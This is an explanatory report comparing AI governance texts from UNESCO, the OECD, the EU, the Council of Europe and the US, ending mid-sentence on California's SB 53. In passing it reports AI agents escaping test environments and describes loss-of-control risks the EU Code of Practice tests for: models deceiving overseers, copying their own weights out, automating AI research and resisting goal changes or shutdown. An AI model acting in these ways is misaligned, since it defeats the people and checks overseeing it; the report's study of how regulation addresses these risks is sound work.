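The UNESCO Recommendation's sentence on mass surveillance has no exception for national security or for surveillance that a law permits, and it doesn't define its terms. If a city's police use face recognition to look for one missing child, their cameras scan everybody who walks past, and the Recommendation gives no way of telling whether that is mass surveillance. A government wanting to keep its cameras could also point to an earlier paragraph, which allows limits on human rights if they are lawful, necessary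 and proportionate.

The UNESCO recommendation's principle on proportionality states that a human should have the final say wherever a decision might be irreversible or involve life and death. Its principle on human oversight states that people should not, "as a rule", cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, which allows exceptions that the first passage doesn't. Some exceptions are hard to avoid, because a car that brakes automatically for a pedestrian can't wait for its driver to decide. But a government could use the same wording to defend a weapon that selects its own targets, and the recommendation doesn't mention weapons.

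Since 2026, China has required outside review of such systems. Its rule is weaker as written than UNESCO's, but Chinese officials can apply it.

### Advanced AI and the long term

The OECD's ministers came closest to addressing long-term risk in their preamble, where they acknowledged that future AI applications and their implications "may be hard to foresee". They concluded from this that people will adopt AI only if they find it trustworthy. The OECD had asked adherents in December 2023 about the main risks of advanced AI models, but when ministers revised the text five months later, they did not name catastrophe or loss of control among the risks to manage.

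The UNESCO recommendation includes a sentence about the long term. It warns that AI systems "could challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency", which raises concerns about matters including human self-understanding, autonomy, worth and dignity.

This concern is distinct from loss of control, although "agency" and "autonomy" appear in discussions of both. The harm could happen even if every AI system obeyed every instruction. If a country's composers, judges and doctors all used AI that did their work better than they could, many of them might wonder what they were still good at, or whether their judgement still mattered, even though the AI stopped whenever they told it to. Conversely, if an AI agent copied itself beyond its operators' reach, that would be a loss of control, but it might not change people's sense of what it is to be human.

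The remedies also differ. Engineers can try to build a system that can't resist shutdown, but shutting a system down wouldn't restore a person's sense of worth. That depends more on schools, employers and culture, which UNESCO usually works on.

The two concerns overlap in passive loss of control, which happens gradually as people rely too much on AI. UNESCO's oversight principle partly addresses this, stating that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". That holds as long as people can take control back. A government that had dismissed everyone who knew how to run the tax system without AI would still be responsible for the system but might be unable to run it.

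The sentence on the long term is in the section on scope and does not directly create a duty. The closest provision to such a duty comes much later, and it is that governments should encourage research into how long-term interaction with AI affects people, especially children.

| | OECD, as revised in 2024 | UNESCO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, superintelligence, extinction | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
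| Long-term concern | Future applications are hard to foresee | Human self-understanding, agency and dignity |
| Strongest duty for highly capable AI | People can override, repair or decommission it | Humans have the final say on irreversible decisions |
| Uses ruled out | None | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Main verb | "Should" | "Should", with "must" in places, mostly on human rights |

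A search for the word "existential" would find it once in UNESCO's text, in a sentence about ecosystems.

In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's website on 4 December 2026, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé discussed AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that had escaped their test environments. Writing for themselves and not for the OECD, they argued that ordinary risk management depends on estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is, and that for many new AI risks nobody can make those estimates with confidence. The OECD's fifth principle relies on this kind of risk management. They recommended that governments also make society less vulnerable, limit how far harm can spread, and keep their ability to change course.

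### How the OECD and UNESCO follow up

The OECD relies on self-reporting. Twice a year it invites a contact person in each participating government to describe new AI policies in a structured survey, and it publishes the answers in an online database, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 reported by adherents and the EU. Of the 46 adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. Only a few countries had one in 2017.

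The large number of initiatives is weak evidence of commitment to the principles, though the OECD's reviewers took it as proof. A count gives the same weight to a grant for start-ups and a law on audits, and governments might have adopted many of these policies anyway, since most want an AI industry. Better evidence comes from Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, which told the OECD they had drawn on the principles for their national strategies. The reviewers also acknowledged that arrangements for evaluating whether a strategy works were "still rare".

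A newer tool, the OECD's *AI Index*, compares countries by numerical indicators. Its five components match the five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research spending and skills. It has no separate component for any of the five principles on rights, transparency and safety, so a country could score well even if nobody had checked whether its developers can shut their systems down. The index covers only OECD members, and the OECD says it is "not intended as a country ranking".

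The OECD's digital policy committee must also report to the organisation's Council on whether the Recommendation is working and still relevant. The next report is due by May 2029, and after that the committee may wait up to ten years. In 2026 the OECD published guidance for companies on how to find and address harm from their AI. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, called the guidance useful in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but complained that it failed to identify many of the risks to people and the environment.

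UNESCO's procedure is even less demanding. Member states should monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently", and they "may wish to consider" setting up an ethics commission or an observatory. UNESCO promised them a method for assessing the ethical impact of a particular AI system and a readiness assessment, which helps a government judge how well its laws, institutions, infrastructure and skills equip it to carry out the Recommendation.

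CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a survey of national AI policies by an American non-profit, lists the readiness assessments among the main developments of 2024 and reports that "many countries" had carried them out. Even an exact count would not show how many countries comply, because the assessment is only for "interested" governments and measures capacity. A state with excellent engineers, fast networks and a well-staffed AI ministry could use that capacity to protect its citizens' privacy or to monitor them.

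### A state that endorsed the surveillance clause and breaks it

China joined in adopting the sentence on mass surveillance in the same year that MERICS reported on its surveillance and ethnic profiling of Uyghurs.

A Uyghur shopkeeper flagged by surveillance cameras would have a good case under the UNESCO Recommendation's wording, which says AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance. Officials might answer that the cameras are for counter-terrorism and that this is not "mass surveillance". But ethnic profiling also conflicts with the Recommendation's principle on fairness and non-discrimination, whether or not the cameras count as mass surveillance.

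The UNESCO Recommendation gives a person harmed by a government's AI cameras nobody outside that government to take the case to. The government that installed the cameras should itself assess its AI systems, prohibit any that would violate its human rights obligations, investigate harm and compensate the victims. UNESCO can offer that government methods, training and advice, but the Recommendation gives UNESCO no inspectors and contains no procedure for individual complaints.

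Under the Recommendation, developers in a country with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they export, so a European firm that sold face recognition for use in Xinjiang would also be acting against the Recommendation. The clause is voluntary, like the rest, but a government could enforce it through export controls. The final paragraph states that nobody may read the text as approving acts contrary to human rights, so the Chinese government cannot cite its endorsement of the text as a defence.

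Only publicity remains, and UNESCO was careful with it from the start. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Gabriela Ramos, the agency's lead spokeswoman on the text, called such technologies invasive when she explained the prohibition to reporters, but did not name any country or company that used them. UNESCO needs its members' consent for everything it does, so it has good reason to avoid accusing one of them. The shopkeeper would be no better off under the Recommendation in any other member state that did the same, unless that state's courts could help her.

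Eight days after the UNESCO vote, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch praised the recommendation's wording on mass surveillance and on the rights of people affected by AI, and wrote that such language was "sorely" missing from the European Commission's draft AI Act.

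## The European Union's ethics guidelines and the law built on them

The draft AI Act that AlgorithmWatch criticised in 2021 grew partly out of a voluntary text, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A group of 52 experts chosen by the European Commission (the EU's executive) published it in April 2019. Much of what they asked for is now in the AI Act, which allows fines of 3% or more of a company's worldwide turnover. The guidelines contain very little about long-term risk because the experts could not agree on it. Long-term risk entered EU law later, by a different route.

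### Four principles, seven requirements and a checklist

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members came from 28 countries and included academics, company employees, trade unionists and consumer advocates. They had nine months to write the guidelines. The draft they published in December 2018 received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

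In the final version, AI is trustworthy only if it is lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part is based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", meaning that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. The draft had a fifth principle, beneficence or "do good", which Smuha lists among the points the members argued about most.

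From the four principles the group derived seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about a system and step in when it goes wrong.
2. Technical robustness and safety: it withstands attack, gives reliable results and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: its developers protect personal data and check the quality of what they train on.
4. Transparency: they keep records, can explain decisions, and tell people that they are dealing with AI.
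5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and works for people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: they consider its effects on democracy, work and the climate.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine it, and people it harms can get redress.

The last chapter turns each requirement into questions for developers. Those on oversight include whether there is a stop button, and whether pressing it ends the whole operation, ends part of it or hands control to a person. Developers can't answer such questions by declaring a commitment to human values, so the checklist is more useful than most of the texts of 2018 and 2019. The group had wanted to try it on real systems before publishing, but Smuha reports that there was no time. Companies tested it afterwards, and the group issued a revised list in July 2020.

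Answering the questions is voluntary, however, because the guidelines are only advice. A firm that ignored them in 2019 faced no legal penalty unless it also broke an existing law.

### The red lines that became "concerns"

The group had asked two of its members to work out what nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the pair held several workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI that hides that it is AI.

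Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives had pressed for the deletion. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had made sure of it. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the published account comes from the losing side. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had already softened the wording by calling the four subjects "critical concerns", and the members wrote above the list that they had not agreed how far each one was a concern.

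Three of the four returned in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

| Proposed red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | "Fundamental ethical concerns", but they might also reduce collateral damage | Does not apply to military AI |
| Scoring citizens | Endangers freedom; people should ideally be able to opt out | Bans scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or that count against people in unrelated settings |
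| Automatic identification by face | Strong concerns where no law clearly warrants it | Bans live use by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or stopping a terrorist attack |
| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Providers must tell people, unless it is obvious |

A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have more exceptions than Metzinger wanted. But unlike UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance, they specify which searches police may run, and courts can enforce those limits.

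### The fight over long-term risk

The December draft also had a fifth concern, headed "Potential longer-term concerns", which it warned had proved "highly controversial" among the members. It gave three examples: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them), and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The draft described all three as "very distant". Like principle 21 of the Asilomar list, it considered the size of a harm as well as its probability, and it concluded that society should fund research to reduce the uncertainty.

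The footnotes made bolder claims than the main text. One warned that a self-improving AGI might stop being aligned with human values, even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing guarantees that goals survive repeated redesign. Another said that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights.

The final version keeps a short paragraph, which says that long-term concerns can be "hypothesized" and need regular assessment, but not who should assess them. The examples were moved to a single footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the change when they wrote that the section had "disappeared completely" except for the footnote.

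Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed, so industry does not seem to have been behind the cut. This fits Smuha's account that the members debated AGI and moral agents "until the last hour of the last meeting" and often did not split along the lines between companies, academics and campaigners. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but they disagreed about whether AGI was one.

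The group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. This favoured members who wanted passages removed, because a few who were ready to walk out could get a passage cut, while those who wanted to keep it could only threaten to walk out too. CSER notes that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded research on extreme risks, was one of the 52 members. He and every other member signed the final version. Smuha points out that any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but none did.

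### Metzinger's criticism and the replies

Metzinger attacked the guidelines in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they came out. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints extracts. He called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world, since the United States and China had "nothing comparable". *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes his complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, agreed with him and had helped him with wording that the group did not adopt.

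The claim about China was out of date on long-term risk seven weeks later, when the Beijing AI Principles recommended research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence in their main text. The European guidelines had covered the subject in a footnote.

Metzinger's larger charge was that companies engage in "ethics washing", prolonging debates about ethics to delay laws. The group's make-up gave him some support. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 members came from companies or their lobby groups, and only four were experts in ethics. The group had also stopped work on its recommendations for legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late, and delaying the recommendations suited opponents of a law.

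Smuha answered the charge, though not in a direct reply to Metzinger. She argued that the group shouldn't be blamed for producing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had asked for them. She added that industry could not impose its views because the members worked by consensus. In June 2019, she noted, the same experts recommended that the EU explore binding rules on the critical concerns and consider compulsory audits and pre-release checks for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives.

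Her second point only partly answers Metzinger, because he complained about what was missing, and a group that can't impose a text can still block one. Her third point is stronger. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, so if companies hoped that ethics would replace regulation, they failed. By then Metzinger had turned his criticism to the Commission. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in *Tagesspiegel Background* in 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist from the group, complained that the Commission's plans for legislation ignored its own experts.

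Two smaller disputes ended in partial agreement. Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can deserve trust. The final guidelines explain that the term covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine. He also told a meeting at the European Parliament in March 2019 that no non-negotiable red lines were left, but he acknowledged in his slides (Metzinger, 2019) that some situations have no ethically acceptable trade-off. According to Smuha, the guidelines say that in such a case the system "should not proceed in that form". This falls short of a red line because no one other than the developer has to decide when it applies.

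### Human oversight, from a guideline to a fine

The first of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines is human agency and oversight, and the guidelines describe three degrees of oversight. A person may approve each decision (human in the loop), watch the system and step in when needed (human on the loop), or decide whether and how to use it (human in command). The less a person can oversee a system, the more its developers should test it. The requirement applies to every kind of AI, including spam filters and weapons.

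The AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, education, credit, policing and medical devices. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Under article 14, it must design the software so that a recruiter can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard a ranking, and stop the software with a button or something similar. The design must also enable the recruiter to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Article 26 separately requires the employer to assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to overrule the software.

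If the software hides every applicant outside the top 50, the vendor is in breach, since nobody can overrule a ranking they can't see. If the employer also gives its recruiter only ten seconds to review each applicant who is shown, the employer is probably in breach too. A national authority could order both to change their practice and fine each of them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000.

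The Act made only part of the 2019 guidelines binding. Outside the high-risk categories, it only encourages companies to follow voluntary codes that draw on the guidelines. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, lists all seven requirements, but no authority can fine a company for ignoring it.

Technical standards will largely determine what counts as enough oversight, because a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standard on oversight was still in development in December 2025, when AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, published practical advice for the interim. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing this part of the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, arguing mainly that standards were missing. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates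 in May 2026. Under that agreement, article 14 applies to hiring software from 2 December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines were published.

China's compulsory ethics review happens before a project starts, whereas EU authorities mostly check products that are on sale or about to be.

### How long-term risk came back

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use, so it contained little on models that could be used for many purposes. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace most of the chapter's duties with self-regulation by companies, but failed.

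The chapter's strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their possible effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. A model is presumed to carry such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need

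6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

and would be just over the line. Developers can argue that such a model is harmless, and the Commission can add a smaller one that it considers equally capable.

Under article 55, the developer must test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't mention loss of control, but recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models. This is close to the footnote on self-improving AGI that the experts could not accept in 2019. The Act avoids the words AGI and superintelligence, so its drafters did not have to settle whether either is realistic.

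The scope of these duties has a gap. They assume that a company places a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory might keep its strongest model inside the company and use it to design the next one. The laboratory would say this use is not essential to a product, at least until the next model went on sale, and by then the dangerous period might be over.

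### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work on technical safeguards.

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory that provides a model with systemic risk to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

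1. Before release, the company writes down levels of risk in measurable terms, and says which levels it would accept and why.
2. It tests whether the model can do things that would make loss of control possible, such as deceiving its overseers, copying itself or automating AI research. It also looks for tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals.
3. It compares the results with its own levels, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back.
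4. It sends a report on all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
5. If something goes wrong later, it reports that too. It has five days to report a serious security breach, and the Code counts a model that copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company as one.

An official can check whether each step took place. The third step is the weakest, because the company chooses the level of risk it will accept. The AI Office can challenge a level that looks reckless, but the Code sets no maximum figure. The Code also has no absolute limits like the five from the Beijing dialogue of 2024, so a developer whose model could copy itself might still satisfy the Code by explaining why the risk was acceptable.

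Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in article 55 are binding. Signatories get a recognised way to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the Commission by their own methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Developers commonly made that complaint about copyright and paperwork, but xAI's partial signature shows that a company could object to those chapters and still accept the one on catastrophic risk. No major Chinese developer was on the list, although the Act applies to any that offers its models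 in the EU.

### What applies in late 2026

| Duty | First date of application | Change in the agreement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Adds AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children, from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 | No delay |
| Telling people about AI and labelling its output | 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
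| High-risk uses such as hiring, including human oversight | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties on catastrophic risk came into force before most of the duties on ordinary harm, the reverse of what a reader of the 2019 guidelines would have expected. Developers of frontier models have had to assess the risk of loss of control since August 2025, but job applicants whom software rejects unfairly still have to wait for article 14 to apply.

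The Commission could not fine that developer during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the EU, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Four months is too short to judge how firmly it will use these powers. National authorities enforce the bans, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. In January 2026 the Commission opened one of the first big European cases over a chatbot under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The investigation concerns sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot of the social network X.

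### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI that countries outside Europe can join. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. No signatory had ratified it by the end of 2025.

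Once in force, the convention will require governments to make sure that public bodies using AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government can apply the same rules to private companies or deal with them in some other way, and the convention exempts national security. It sets no fines and doesn't mention AGI or loss of control. It requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but lets that party decide.

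## United States federal AI principles from 2020 to 2026

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, under President Joe Biden. Donald Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but some older lists of federal AI principles remained in place. None of the federal lists warns of AGI or human extinction. California and New York, however, have passed laws that define catastrophic harm from AI and fine developers who don't prepare for it.

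### Two lists from Trump's first term

In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, gave regulators ten principles to consider before making rules about AI in the private sector. OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) covers subjects such as fairness, disclosure and safety, but it mostly urges agencies to limit regulation. Agencies must avoid "a precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossible standard, and should consider new rules only after deciding that regulation is necessary.

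OMB limited the memo to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specialised tasks, so it gives regulators no guidance on AGI. Under the memo's principle on risk, agencies should weigh expected costs against expected benefits. Like principle 21 of the Asilomar list, this could justify a lot of effort to prevent an unlikely catastrophe, but the memo covers only catastrophes that narrow AI might cause, such as a failure of the software that runs a power grid. No administration appears to have formally withdrawn the memo.

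Trump's order *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020) sets nine principles for the government's own use of AI. Agencies' AI must be lawful, worth its risks, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. Under the monitoring principle, agencies should be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results conflict with its intended use.

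Unlike most lists of AI principles from that year, the order includes a procedure for applying its principles. For example, a benefits agency that uses fraud-detection software none of its staff can explain must include the software in a yearly inventory and, within 120 days of completing the inventory, plan to fix or retire it. The agency should then "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, if it has the resources. The order excludes defence, national security and research, so a federal laboratory could experiment with a self-improving model without having to follow any of the nine principles.

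This list has lasted the longest of the federal lists. Biden left it in place, and Congress told OMB to consider its principles when writing guidance for agencies (CustomsMobile reproduces the provision). Trump built on the list again in 2025.

### The Defense Department's five principles

The Defense Department adopted its own AI principles in February 2020. The department's *A Closer Look* lists five, which are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the most relevant to loss of control. According to AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it requires the department to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can "disengage or deactivate" if they show unintended behaviour. The OECD added a comparable clause only in 2024.

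The principles are internal policy and are still in use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, describes the department's "Responsible AI" programme as the way it puts them into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the programme had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, when the department reported 378 uses of AI. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

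The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. In November the department renamed its central AI office to match Trump's "Super Intelligence" order and redesigned the website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the department to publish as much as the old office had. The principles require an off switch, but it is of little use if nobody has checked that it works, and outsiders now find it harder to tell whether anyone has.

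### The Blueprint of 2022 and Biden's order of 2023

The White House science office under Biden published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. For example, a tenant rejected by screening software should be able to learn why and ask a person to review the decision.

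The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights created no legal rights. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described it as non-binding, and no one could sue under it. The Blueprint addresses harm to individuals and does not discuss loss of control over AI, though it says developers should consider not releasing an unsafe system. The Trump administration removed it from the White House website in January 2025. It had imposed no legal duties that needed repealing.

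Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), came closer to addressing long-term risk than any of the lists. It required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Its definition of the models it was concerned with included a list of dangerous abilities, one of which was "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

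Trump revoked the order containing that definition on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. Three days later he signed another, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made American dominance the aim of federal AI policy. A later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes Biden's approach as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

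The break was less complete for the government's own use of AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, describes the Biden and Trump memos on that subject as each being an "intermediate instrument" that turns general principles into procedures. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced Biden's memo but kept many of its safeguards. Agencies still have to assess the impact of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, test it before use, monitor it and provide human oversight.

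### How the Unbiased AI Principles became contract terms

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025, sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The same principle bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

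The order does not oblige any company to change its model. Instead, it tells agencies to buy only models that comply. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explained how in December. Suppose a housing agency wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions:

1. The agency puts both principles into its call for bids and makes compliance a condition of payment.
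2. The vendor hands over its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and test results, guides for users, and a way to report bad answers. The agency can ask for more, such as the results of political bias tests or the standing instructions that shape the model's answers.
3. An employee notices that the chatbot invents facts about the history of public housing, and reports it.
4. The vendor gets a reasonable period to correct the fault.
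5. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract and charge it for the cost of removing the chatbot.

This gives two very short principles more force than the Blueprint's 2022 list had. They may also affect models used outside government, because a company might adjust one model for everyone rather than maintain a separate federal version.

But the principles don't apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. They are encouraged but not required for national security systems, and OMB exempted models that agencies get free under open-source licences and AI that contractors use incidentally. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, or before they extend them. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless its director renews it. The Pentagon has since given its buyers guidance that supports the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance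 on AI procurements*).

It is also unclear what would count as a breach. OMB set no pass mark for truthfulness or neutrality, and Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor can meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgements it has built in, so a vendor that published slanted instructions might have a better defence than one that hid them.

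The order does use the phrase "existential threat", but for the threat it says DEI poses to reliable AI. Procurement rules can address more than bias. For example, a president could use the same contract terms to buy only from developers that have tested whether their models resist shutdown. That requirement would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

| Text | Issuer | Legal force | Status in December 2026 | Closest wording to loss of control |
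|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles, 2020 | Defense Department | Internal policy | In use, with few staff to oversee them | People can "disengage or deactivate" systems |
| Ten principles for regulators, 2020 | OMB | Guidance to agencies | Apparently never withdrawn | None; narrow AI only |
| Nine principles for agencies, 2020 | President Trump | Binds civilian agencies | In force | Agencies can "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems |
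| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | White House science office | None | Abandoned | Developers may have to withdraw an unsafe system |
| Order on safe AI, 2023 | President Biden | Bound agencies; reporting duties for developers | Revoked in January 2025 | "Evasion of human control or oversight" |
| Unbiased AI Principles, 2025 | President Trump | Condition of federal contracts | In force | None |

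### What the federal government does about advanced models

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), partly returned to a danger that Biden's order had covered. Under the new order, the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing, and it doesn't cover biological weapons, deception or self-improvement.

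The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. It warns that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. There is no published principle for when the government will compel a developer in this way.

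Federal texts still mention control when they discuss the government's own AI systems. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

The White House accord of September 2026 contains the only federal AI principles for private developers. Mascellino reports that under the accord, companies should monitor their models' alignment as well as their capabilities, and make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Because the companies promise to prevent this form of loss of control, the accord is stronger on the subject than any federal list since Biden's order. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief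 executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Trump has played down the extreme risks. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* relayed a Reuters report that he blamed "very negative forces" for raising scenarios that would not happen (Chen, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, 2026). He has also argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). The White House website that presents his policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, states that America is in a race for super intelligence and "We intend to win it." Because the term "super intelligence" now covers all AI, the statement doesn't show whether the government wants to build the kind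 of system that scientists asked it to prohibit in 2025.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York law

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

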